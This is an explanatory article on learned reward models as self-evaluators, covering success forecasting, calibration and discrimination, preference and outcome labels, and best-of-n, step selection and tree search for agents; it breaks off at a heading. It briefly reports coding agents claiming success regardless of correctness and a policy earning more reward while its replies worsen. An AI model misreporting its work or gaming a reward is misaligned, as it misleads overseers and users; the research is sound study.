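# Learned reward models as self-evaluators: can a system predict the success of its own actions before taking them?

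## What does it mean for a system to predict the success of its own actions?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns to score an action or a piece of work as people would, or according to how it would actually turn out. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In a game, the reward can be based on who wins, but most work has no such built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research programme for supplying one. A user gives feedback on what the system does, a second model learns from that feedback, and its scores then serve as rewards. The programme relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it.

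A system that must act now, but will get feedback late or never, can also use a reward model to score its options first and treat the scores as forecasts. In self-evaluation, the acting model or an evaluator inside the same system predicts how the system's own actions will turn out. How far to trust the forecasts depends on exactly what they predict.

### Three patches and no tests

A coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files by itself) receives a report that a billing program crashes whenever it exports an invoice for a customer with no name on file. The agent could write one of three patches. Patch A skips nameless customers during export, patch B inserts a placeholder name when the program loads the record, and patch C changes the database so that every customer must have a name. Each starts with one edit and needs several more in other files before it is ready to submit.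 The project has no tests for the export, so the agent cannot try the patches out, and the maintainers will find out next week whether the one it submits works.

The state, $s$, is all the information the agent has at a given moment: the report, the code, and its edits so far. An action, $a$, is something the agent can do in that state, such as making the first edit of patch A. The policy is the part of the system that produces actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each possible action. This agent's policy might start on patch A half the time and on B or C a quarter of the time each. The reward is 1 if the submitted patch fixes the crash and 0 if it doesn't, and there is no reward before submission.

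Two quantities now follow. The value $V(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from state $s$ if it carries on with its current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. Because the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the very end, the expectation collapses into a probability:

$$V(s) = 1 \cdot P(\text{success} \mid s) + 0 \cdot P(\text{failure} \mid s) = P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

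The same step works for $Q$, as a short lemma in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (2023) shows. But $V$ is no longer simply the probability of success if rewards shrink with delay (discounting) or include a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, therefore set that penalty to zero before reading $V$ as the probability of a correct final answer.

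Suppose someone could replay the situation thousands of times, and found that starting on A ends in a working fix 40% of the time, on B 80%, and on C 20%. Those are the three action values. Weighting them by how often the policy picks each one gives

$$V(s) = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

The advantage of an action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much it changes the chance of success. The advantage is −0.05 for A, +0.35 for B and −0.25 for C. So A, the patch this agent chooses most often, is slightly worse than the agent's average, and an accurate score would let the system do much better without any new coding skill. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses the link between advantage and success to explain how rewarding only final answers can still strengthen good intermediate steps.

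Within a single state, ranking actions by $Q$ and by advantage gives the same order, because advantage subtracts the same $V$ from each action's $Q$. The two rankings can differ when a search compares steps taken from different states. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Rewarding Progress* where a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising state ranks higher on $Q$ than a step that raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. They conclude that scores for individual steps should measure progress.

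All these numbers depend on the policy as well as the bug. They would be higher for a much better programmer working on the same bug. A good enough programmer might recover even from patch C, and the three opening edits would then score alike. Setlur and colleagues point out that very capable policies succeed equally often after good and bad steps, so their values barely distinguish between the two.

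### What the forecast is about

Discussions of self-evaluation often run together three different predictions.

One such prediction concerns the quality of a finished candidate. Suppose the agent has chosen B, made all the follow-up edits and now has a complete patch. The patch already either works or doesn't, so a score of 0.7 reflects only the evaluator's uncertainty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use P(True) for the probability a model gives to a specific answer being correct. An outcome reward model, which scores only completed work, makes the same kind of prediction.

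The chance that an action leads to eventual success, $Q$, differs from whether the action itself is correct, because $Q$ also depends on everything the policy does afterwards, including its mistakes and repairs. A flawless first edit can have a low $Q$ if the agent can't manage the follow-up, and a clumsy one can have a high $Q$ if the agent reliably fixes its mistakes. Davidov and colleagues therefore object to stopping rules that rely on labelling intermediate answers as right or wrong, because the model may later change a correct answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. The term "process reward model" is used for models that score each step in either sense: some learn from human labels whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance of eventual success.

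A system can also predict whether it can do the task at all, before it has a particular patch to evaluate. Kadavath and colleagues call this P(IK), for "I know", and take as its true value the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are correct. That fraction is $V$ at the starting state. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend it to long tasks with tools as P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". A model that learns to predict P(IK) may be learning how hard questions are in general rather than anything specific to itself. Kadavath and colleagues raise this concern about their own method and only partly resolve it.

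"At all" is also ambiguous. An agent with a 0.45 chance of fixing a bug on each attempt has a $1 - 0.55^3 \approx 0.83$ chance of producing at least one working patch in three independent attempts. So it may be able to fix the bug and still submit a broken patch, because it cannot tell which of the three works.

In the billing example, an evaluator could give 0.45 for the task and 0.80 for starting on B, then reject the finished B patch as broken. These three judgments are consistent and can all be correct.

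Success also has to be defined. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents operating business software almost always reported success, whether or not their solution was right. The software raised errors for malformed code but seldom for poor choices or breaches of company policy, so the agents correctly judged that their code had run but mistook this for completing the task.

### When the forecast comes, and from where

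Before any attempt, the agent has only the bug report and the code. A forecast at this point takes little compute, and it can determine whether the agent attempts the job or passes it to someone else.

Midway through a task, the agent must decide whether to continue. Davidov and colleagues analyse a simple rule of stopping once $V$ falls below the value of the fallback. If handing the bug to a human engineer is worth 0.3 on the same scale, the agent should start, because 0.45 is higher, but give up if its chances have dropped to 0.2 after two files.

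After an agent drafts a patch but before it submits it, the agent can evaluate the complete patch without anyone outside having seen it. Writing the draft was technically a series of actions, but submitting it is the action with consequences, so judging the draft still counts as predicting success before acting. The agent can also compare several drafts at this point.

Kaddour and colleagues report forecasts of success at all three moments for one coding task. The forecast was 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% for the completed patch. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, gave 85%, but the patch failed. One failure is weak evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 92% should still be wrong about 8% of the time. One would expect later forecasts to be better because they use more information. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which compared confidence before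 and after answering, found that they usually were, but Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' later forecasts tended to be worse.

The "self" in self-evaluation also has several meanings. In the most literal one, a model writes the patch, and the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), is then asked in a fresh prompt how likely the patch is to work. Kaddour and colleagues set up their experiments this way. This need not involve introspection, since the model reads the patch as text. In Kadavath and colleagues' setup, the model had no way to distinguish words it had written from words someone else had supplied.

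A critic is a separate estimator of $V$ that trains alongside the policy, on the policy's own attempts, so it predicts that policy's success. Davidov and colleagues use a similar estimator, a small network that takes the language model's internal activations as input at every token and estimates the chance of a correct final answer. They train this network after the policy has stopped changing.

In the loosest sense, a system predicts the success of its own actions even if the prediction comes from a separate reward model that engineers installed in it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *SWE-RM*, for almost exactly the situation of the three patches. The model reads the full record of a coding agent's work and, without running any code, outputs a probability that the agent has resolved the issue. It was trained on attempts by more than one policy, so it is not specialized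 to the agent it judges.

A model that evaluates its own actions probably fails in different ways from one that relies on a separate reward model. If a model misunderstands how customers without names get into the database, it will likely repeat the mistake when it checks its own patch. A separate reward model might catch that error but make others.

### How good is a forecaster?

Here are six made-up forecasts by one evaluator, each for a finished patch to a different bug, with what happened afterwards.

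| Bug | Forecast of success | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | fixed | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.90 | fixed | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | not fixed | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 0.80 | not fixed | 0.6400 |
| 5 | 0.80 | not fixed | 0.6400 |
| 6 | 0.70 | not fixed | 0.4900 |

Discrimination is the ability to score successes above failures, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Two successes and four failures make eight pairs, and the success scores higher in all eight, so the AUROC is 1. If bug 3 had scored 0.92, it would have ranked above bug 2, and the AUROC would have been 7/8.

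Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often success occurs. For example, about 80% of the patches with a forecast of 80% should work. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, and six are too few to measure it properly, but the evaluator is plainly overconfident here. Its average forecast is 0.83 and a third of the patches worked, so its overconfidence is the difference, +0.50.

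The Brier score is the mean of the last column, about 0.42. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Although this evaluator ranks the patches perfectly, it scores worse than one that gives every patch a probability of 0.5, which would score 0.25. An evaluator that gives every patch a probability of one third would be perfectly calibrated on these six and have a Brier score of 0.22, but it could not tell the patches apart (AUROC 0.5, counting ties as half).

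Confidence that is on the wrong scale is easier to repair than confidence that ranks answers poorly. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied a language model on olympiad mathematics whose stated confidence averaged 79% while its accuracy was 52%, with an AUROC of 0.72. They fitted a rising curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on some problems and applied it to others. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.278 to 0.008, but the AUROC hardly moved, because a rising curve does not reorder the answers. Another model's AUROC was close to chance or below it, so rescaling could not make its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling also needs known outcomes from similar tasks, which a system without feedback may not have. Since self-reported confidence is so often on the wrong scale, *How Uncertainty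 Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) judges it by AUROC alone.

To rank options, such as three patches for one bug, an agent needs a score that separates good from bad options for the same task. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC over all questions, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question. In the paper's experiments, the best calibrated of four ways to extract a model's confidence ranked the right answer above a wrong one in only 52% of same-question pairs, compared with 62% for the method that worked best in practice. Jiang and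 colleagues trained a predictor that raised the overall AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81 but chose between candidates no better than before, because its strongest clue was identical for all the candidates in a batch.

A system needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to act at all. If a working patch gains $g$ and a broken one loses $c$, submitting is better than doing nothing when the probability of success exceeds $c/(g+c)$. With equal stakes, this threshold is 0.5. The evaluator in the table gives all six patches a probability above 0.5, so the agent submits two good patches and four bad ones, for a net loss of $2c$. The evaluator ranks the patches perfectly, but this doesn't prevent the loss because the decision depends on the probabilities themselves. Good decisions also require some ability to discriminate between working and broken patches. The evaluator that always gives one third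 avoids the loss by never submitting anything, but it also forgoes two working fixes.

Quotas are an exception. If the agent must submit its best third and hand over the rest, only the ranking matters, and the evaluator in the table picks the right two. Davidov and colleagues likewise note that any distortion that preserves the order is harmless when a fixed share of cases must be abandoned, but that the numbers need to be calibrated when the threshold represents the real worth of the fallback.

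A reward model has to be more reliable when its scores are used as training rewards than when they are used only to pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best patch from a batch. Training ran smoothly with one and collapsed with the other, which separated successes from failures less well and had about three times the calibration error. If a model gives a score of 0.9 to attempts that succeed 60% of the time, training reinforces those attempts too strongly.

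## How does a system learn to score actions from preferences or outcomes?

The meaning of a reward model's score depends on the labels the model learned from. The maintainers of the billing program could create labels by reading two patches and picking the one they like better, or by installing each patch and recording whether the crash stops.

### Choices between two responses

The usual way to turn choices into scores uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its modern use in training AI systems goes back to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by assuming that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. For example, an item three times as strong as its rival should win three times out of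 four.

A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so the next step is to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ leaves only the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities of separate choices multiply, so taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison of two responses to a prompt $x$ then adds this amount to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

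$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the model gives patch B a score of 1.2 and patch A a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$ that a maintainer prefers B. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the maintainer chooses B and $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$ if the maintainer chooses A. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected patch, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so choices the model considered less likely change the scores more.

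Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.8, the probability at 69%, and the loss unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes this property. Because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the added constant can also differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. Three broken patches could therefore score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, and so could three working ones. The 69% is the probability that a maintainer picks B over A, which could be high even if both patches fail. An agent can use such scores to rank its patches, but not to determine whether the best one is good enough to submit.

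The network is usually a language model in which engineers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number at each token. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the number at the last token of the response, and the preference labels come from people, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the method can't record ties and assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which isn't always true of people. The method also reduces every quality of a response to one number, so it has to score a safe but useless answer and a useful but risky one on the same scale.

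### Success and failure

An outcome reward model learns from finished attempts, each with a label $y$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give the usual loss for a model that outputs a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

Suppose the model can't distinguish between a group of patches, and 60% of them work. Its average loss on them is $-[0.6\log \hat p + 0.4 \log(1-\hat p)]$, which is lowest where $0.6/\hat p = 0.4/(1-\hat p)$, at $\hat p = 0.6$. Adding a constant to the scores would now increase the loss. This kind of training therefore pushes the model's prediction toward the probability of success, though a real network may miss it, especially on work unlike its training data.

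After its first edit, an agent needs a score for that step alone. The label used to learn this score can record either whether the step is correct or the step's value, which is the chance of eventual success.

The most direct way to estimate the value of a step is to try it. An engineer saves the state right after the first edit of patch B, lets the policy finish the job eight times, and counts the working patches. If three of the eight work, the estimate of $Q$ is 0.375. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625/8} \approx 0.17$, so the true value could easily be 0.25 or 0.5.

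Some training methods don't keep the fraction of continuations that succeed. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in labeling a step 1 if any continuation from it succeeds, so 3 successes in 8 become a 1. That label estimates whether the policy can succeed in several tries, so a model trained on it will be overconfident about a single attempt. If each continuation had only a 10% chance of success, the step would still get a 1 in 57% of cases with eight continuations, and in 81% with the 16 used in *AgentPRM*.

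### Learning from one's own later estimates

Critics avoid these extra runs by learning from whole attempts as they happened. The simplest target for every step is the return, which here is the final 1 or 0. It is unbiased but noisy, since a good edit gets a 0 whenever a later edit ruins the patch. The alternative is to use the critic's own estimate one step later as the target. If the score after the second edit is 0.5, training moves the score after the first edit toward 0.5. These targets vary less, but they carry over the critic's existing errors.

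Xi and colleagues mix the two to train a step-level reward model for agents that shop on a simulated website, follow instructions in a grid world, or craft items in a text game. Write $M_t$ for the model's current score of step $t$, and $R$ for the final outcome at step $T$. With no discounting and no reward before the end, the change in score at each step is $\delta_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$, with $R$ in place of $M_T$ at the last step. The method adds up the present and later changes, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ each time, and adds the sum to the previous score:

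$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

For a patch with three edits, the target for the first edit is $(1-\lambda)M_1 + \lambda(1-\lambda)M_2 + \lambda^2 R$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the model's scores after the first two edits and $R$ is the outcome. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and the patch works ($R = 1$), the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ gives a target of 0.96, because most of the weight is on the outcome. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the target would be 0.68. The outcome counts for less in longer tasks. For the first of 20 steps, its weight is $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38, and the rest goes to the model's own estimates.

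The paper distinguishes the promise of a step, which is $Q$, from its progress, which is the advantage. In these tasks an action always has the same effect, and no reward arrives midway, so the value of a state equals the value of the action that led to it. Progress is then the difference between two consecutive $Q$s, and the loss has a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

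A model that matched every target exactly would make both terms zero, so the progress term affects only which mistakes an imperfect model makes. A score that is 0.1 too high at every step adds nothing to the progress term, but a jump in score without real progress adds a lot. Xi and colleagues motivate the term with an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there. An accurate $Q$ would already reflect the value of this detour, but a rough estimate might score it as a step backward.

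Removing the progress term lowered performance. Labelling by continuations used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the proposed method and gave worse results. When the reward model chose among 64 attempts, continuation labels led to a success rate of 72% in the shopping task and 65.0% in mathematics, compared with 74% and 74.7% for the proposed method. The shopping test had only 100 tasks, so the gap there is two tasks. Some of the mathematics gap may arise because the continuation labels recorded only whether any continuation succeeded, not the fraction that did.

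### Judges that give reasons

All the models so far output a number without explanation. A judge model can instead write an analysis of the response and then give a verdict. The judge can state a score in its text, or engineers can use the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" or sample several verdicts and count the votes.

Writing out reasons seems to help. A survey by Liu and colleagues collects direct comparisons in which judges beat single-number models built on the same language model. In one, choosing among 16 answers to grade-school mathematics problems gave 93.4% accuracy with a judge and about 91% with a single-number model. On harder competition problems outside the training data, with 32 answers, accuracy was 44.6% and about 39% respectively. But judges are slow, and the survey also cites work suggesting that using the same computation to generate more answers can be more efficient.

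Developers often train judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the verdict matches a human preference. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can earn the reward half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same pairs of responses. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a small specialized judge's. On mathematics problems, a right answer with invalid reasoning was very rare. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a language model did the comparing and a judge could have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention. Wang and colleagues then trained judges with an additional reward for making the same core points as the human critic, which also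 improved their verdicts. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained another model to predict this reward for cases without a human critique.

A rubric states the criteria before the judge starts. People can write it, or a language model can generate it from the request, sometimes as a checklist of yes/no questions. The judge assesses the response against each criterion and combines the results into a score. A rubric for the billing bug might have three criteria: the export finishes without a crash, other customers' invoices stay the same, and the code is readable. Patch A would pass all three because it skips nameless customers, and no criterion covers whether those customers get an invoice. Liu and colleagues warn about this kind of gap, which can make the score misleading even when the judge's comments read well.

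### What each label measures, and what it gets wrong

| Label | What the score estimates | Main cost | Built-in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which one raters would pick | Raters' time | Raters' taste, favour for length |
| Final success or failure | Chance that finished work succeeds | A reliable test, or a long wait | Lucky successes, gaps in the test |
| Human verdict on each step | Whether the step is correct | Expert time for every step | High scores for steps the policy can't follow up |
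| Continuations from each step | Chance of success under the current policy | Many extra runs | Sampling noise, lucky successes, labels that go out of date |
| The model's own later estimates | The same chance | Little beyond the attempts themselves | Existing errors copied into the targets |
| Critique or rubric | Fit to stated criteria | Writing the criteria, slow judges | Missing criteria, verdicts with bad reasons |

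Taste is hard to remove because a single score has to represent many people's preferences. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can at least follow a preference that the prompt makes clear. They took 1,097 tasks, had language models write four responses to each in different styles, and then wrote a request to suit each response. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a request for a teenagers' safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right response above a wrong one in 70% of pairs, but ranked it above all three wrong ones only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

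A reward model can learn to reward length itself because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, a longer response is more likely to contain whatever the rater was looking for.

Outcome labels avoid both problems, but, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, they can't separate a sound solution from a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer. Similarly, a faulty patch can pass its tests if they don't cover the case it breaks. Liu and colleagues summarize an early experiment on grade-school mathematics in which outcome and step-level models led to nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 14.8% and 14.1%, but the rate of reasoning errors was 4.4% with the outcome model and 3.5% with the step-level model.

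Every kind of label also depends on the policy that produced the data. Reward models do worse on text unlike their training data. In one experiment in the survey, replacing some words of the responses with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Labels for step values also go out of date as the policy improves. After a month of training, the policy might succeed from the same edit seven times in eight instead of three times in eight.

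### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

Researchers usually test reward models on comparisons kept out of training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users, cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. When a question has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best model at the time of publication averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Because the benchmark compares responses to the same prompt, a high score is evidence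 that a model ranks responses well, but not that its scores are calibrated.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a good guide to how well it picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same language model on seven sets of tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. Other benchmarks have been weaker predictors. Liu and colleagues cite rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 for the original RewardBench. In their own experiment with six step-level models, one that was only moderately good at finding errors came first in four of six tests of selection and search.

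A reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of training with them. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores went with poor results, but all the reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% did about equally well. Some top scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 reward models to train four language models and found correlations between accuracy and improvement below 0.4, some negative. It used another reward model's score as the measure of true quality, but found a similar pattern with a GPT model as judge.

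One explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 has ranked them correctly, but such a small difference provides only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model's scores vary too little across the policy's own responses, no matter how accurately it ranks them.

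It also matters which responses the reward model gets wrong. Shang and colleagues show that overrating a response the policy almost never writes does little harm, and that some errors even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy started out much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one. Trained on the true rewards, it settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave that response a reward of −1, the policy learned to produce the best one without stalling, even though the change would count as an error under ordinary accuracy. An adjusted measure that ignores harmless errors usually predicted training results better, but its correlations with them were still below 0.4.

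Training may also fail when a judge reaches correct verdicts for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. A language model kept improving when trained with the first judge, but got worse when trained with the second, even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the second judge gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first. For instance, a judge might correctly choose the kinder reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but choose it for its bullet points. A model that learned to add bullet points would then earn more reward while its replies got worse. Two judges are too few, however, to establish that unsound reasons caused the decline.

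For training, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model in their own setup rather than simply download the model, so that the reward model starts from the same base model as the policy. Choosing a benchmark that matches the intended use may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track results in both selection and training more closely than those of other benchmarks.

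## How are the scores used to choose an action when no feedback is available?

When the billing agent has no tests to run, it can still use scores to choose among three possible patches, either after completing them or at each edit. The table compares four procedures on a 20-step job, with three options considered at a time.

| Procedure | Steps proposed | Scores computed | Real steps taken | What the score has to get right |
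|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: finish three attempts, submit the top-scored one | 60 | 3 | 60, in separate copies | Which finished attempt is best |
| Step selection: propose three next steps, take the top-scored one | 60 | 60 | 20 | Which step leaves the best chance of success |
| Tree search: the same, with the option of going back | Up to 60 | Up to 60 | 20, plus replayed steps | Whether a step here beats one left behind earlier |
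| World model: predict the result of each step and score the prediction | 60, plus 60 predictions | 60 | 20 | The value of a state that the system has only predicted |

### Finishing several attempts and submitting the best

In best-of-n, the policy makes $n$ separate attempts, a reward model scores each one, and the system submits the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose the agent makes two attempts at the billing bug, each with a 0.45 chance of working. Both work about 20% of the time and both fail about 30% of the time. The score matters only in the other 50% of cases, when exactly one works. If the reward model picks the working patch in 70% of those cases, the agent succeeds with probability $0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.55$. Choosing at random would succeed with probability 0.45, and a perfect reward model would raise that to 0.70.

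Shum and colleagues tested their reward model on 500 real software issues, with 32 attempts at each. Choosing the top-scored attempt raised the share of issues fixed from 51.6% to 62.0% for one coding model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one. Two other methods, which ran generated tests on the attempts, reached at most 54.6% and 67.6% respectively.

An earlier reward model had almost the same AUROC as Shum and colleagues' model on the first coding model's attempts (0.776 against 0.783), yet the attempts it chose fixed only 51.2% of the issues, no better than a single attempt. One likely reason is that this AUROC compares attempts at different issues as well as attempts at the same one. Another likely reason is the length of the attempts. Shum and colleagues found that a reward model limited to 32,000 tokens could read only an eighth of them in full, and that extending the limit to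 256,000 tokens raised the share of issues fixed from 67.4% to 74.4%.

When reward models were trained on fewer than about 5,000 examples, choices sometimes got worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single badly overrated failure can be chosen over a successful attempt.

Where tests exist, an agent can run them instead of relying on learned scores. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running code shows what the program does but may need a separate setup for every task, while learned scores need few resources but sometimes respond to style rather than function. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses an approach between these two, in which a model simulates the test results of each patch three times. The share of issues fixed rose as this method chose among more attempts.

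Best-of-n requires that an attempt have no consequences until the system submits it. An agent can write 32 patches in separate copies of a repository and keep the best one. It can't do the same by sending a customer 32 emails, because the customer would receive all of them.

### Scoring each next step

Step selection avoids this problem because the system carries out only the step it chooses. In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents that answer questions by searching a document collection. At each step, the policy proposes ten actions, each a search query or a final answer. A reward model scores all ten, the system carries out the highest-scoring one, and any documents it finds become part of the next state. This takes little time when actions are short, because the policy can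 write ten queries quickly and only one search runs.

Xiong and colleagues call their reward model a critic, but they trained it on preferences in advance, not alongside the policy. GPT-4o ranked possible actions by whether the agent already had enough evidence to answer, whether a query was precise, and whether it would add new information. The score therefore estimates which action GPT-4o would prefer, not the chance of a correct answer.

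The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with labels from continuations, using questions that require linking several facts. Measured by word overlap with the right answer, the agent's answers scored 57.9% with GPT-4o's labels, 49.6% with continuation labels, and 55.6% with a reward model trained only on final outcomes. Continuation labels did badly because the policy often answered correctly from memory after a useless search, so good and bad queries got similar labels.

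Step selection improved results more consistently for agents that search repeatedly than for agents that answer in one go. Some of the agents that answer in one go got worse on medical exam questions. A reward model trained on a small open model's attempts also helped a different model, GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy on the medical questions rose from 76.8% to 78.1%, or about 17 more correct answers out of 1,273.

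The amount of training data mattered more in medicine than elsewhere. A reward model trained on labels from 250 questions made the agent less accurate on medical questions than it was without one, while training on 1,000 made it more accurate. Considering more candidate actions at each step helped up to a point, but accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates to 71.2% with 20. Xiong and colleagues suspect that larger batches contain more bad actions that fool the reward model, though the drop amounts to about 20 questions and could also be due to chance.

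### Going back to an earlier option

An agent that selects steps one at a time cannot go back on its choices. Tree search keeps a list of promising steps it has not taken and returns to one of them if the current path starts to look worse. Game-playing programs can do this in an exact simulation of the game, but a web agent often has to search on the live site, where some actions cannot be undone.

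*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) is a tree search for web agents. A language model proposes and scores three actions per page, and the system keeps up to four untried actions in its list. To return to an earlier page, it replays the necessary steps in a second browser tab and gives up if a page no longer matches the one it recorded. Before clicking, it flags clicks on most buttons as possibly irreversible. After clicking, it checks whether the browser sent a request that changes data on the server. This check confirmed only about 37% of the flags. After an irreversible action, the system discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree.

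The researchers added the parts one at a time on 155 simulated web tasks, using GPT-4o throughout.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One action per step | 47.7% |
| Plus filtering out actions that can't work | 53.5% |
| Plus several proposed actions per step | 52.9% |
| Plus merging duplicates and varying the prompts | 54.8% |
| Plus plain tree search | 51.6% |
| Plus handling of irreversible actions, and shortcuts for going back | 51.6% |
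| Plus rules about which kinds of action to try first | 58.7% |
| Plus checking pages while going back | 60.0% |

Proposing several actions did not help by itself, and the agent completed five fewer tasks with plain tree search. The largest gain after that came from rules that put safe, reversible actions first and delayed irreversible actions and the decision to stop. There were too few tasks for the smaller differences to mean much, but the scores alone clearly did not make the search work.

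On the full set of 812 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.4% with a limit of 5 steps to 54.6% with a limit of 20. Some of that rise must come from tasks that require more than five steps. About 40% of the successful attempts backtracked at least once.

Tree search also requires more of the scores than step selection does, because it compares actions from different states, where rankings by $Q$ and by progress can differ.

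### Predicting the result of an action

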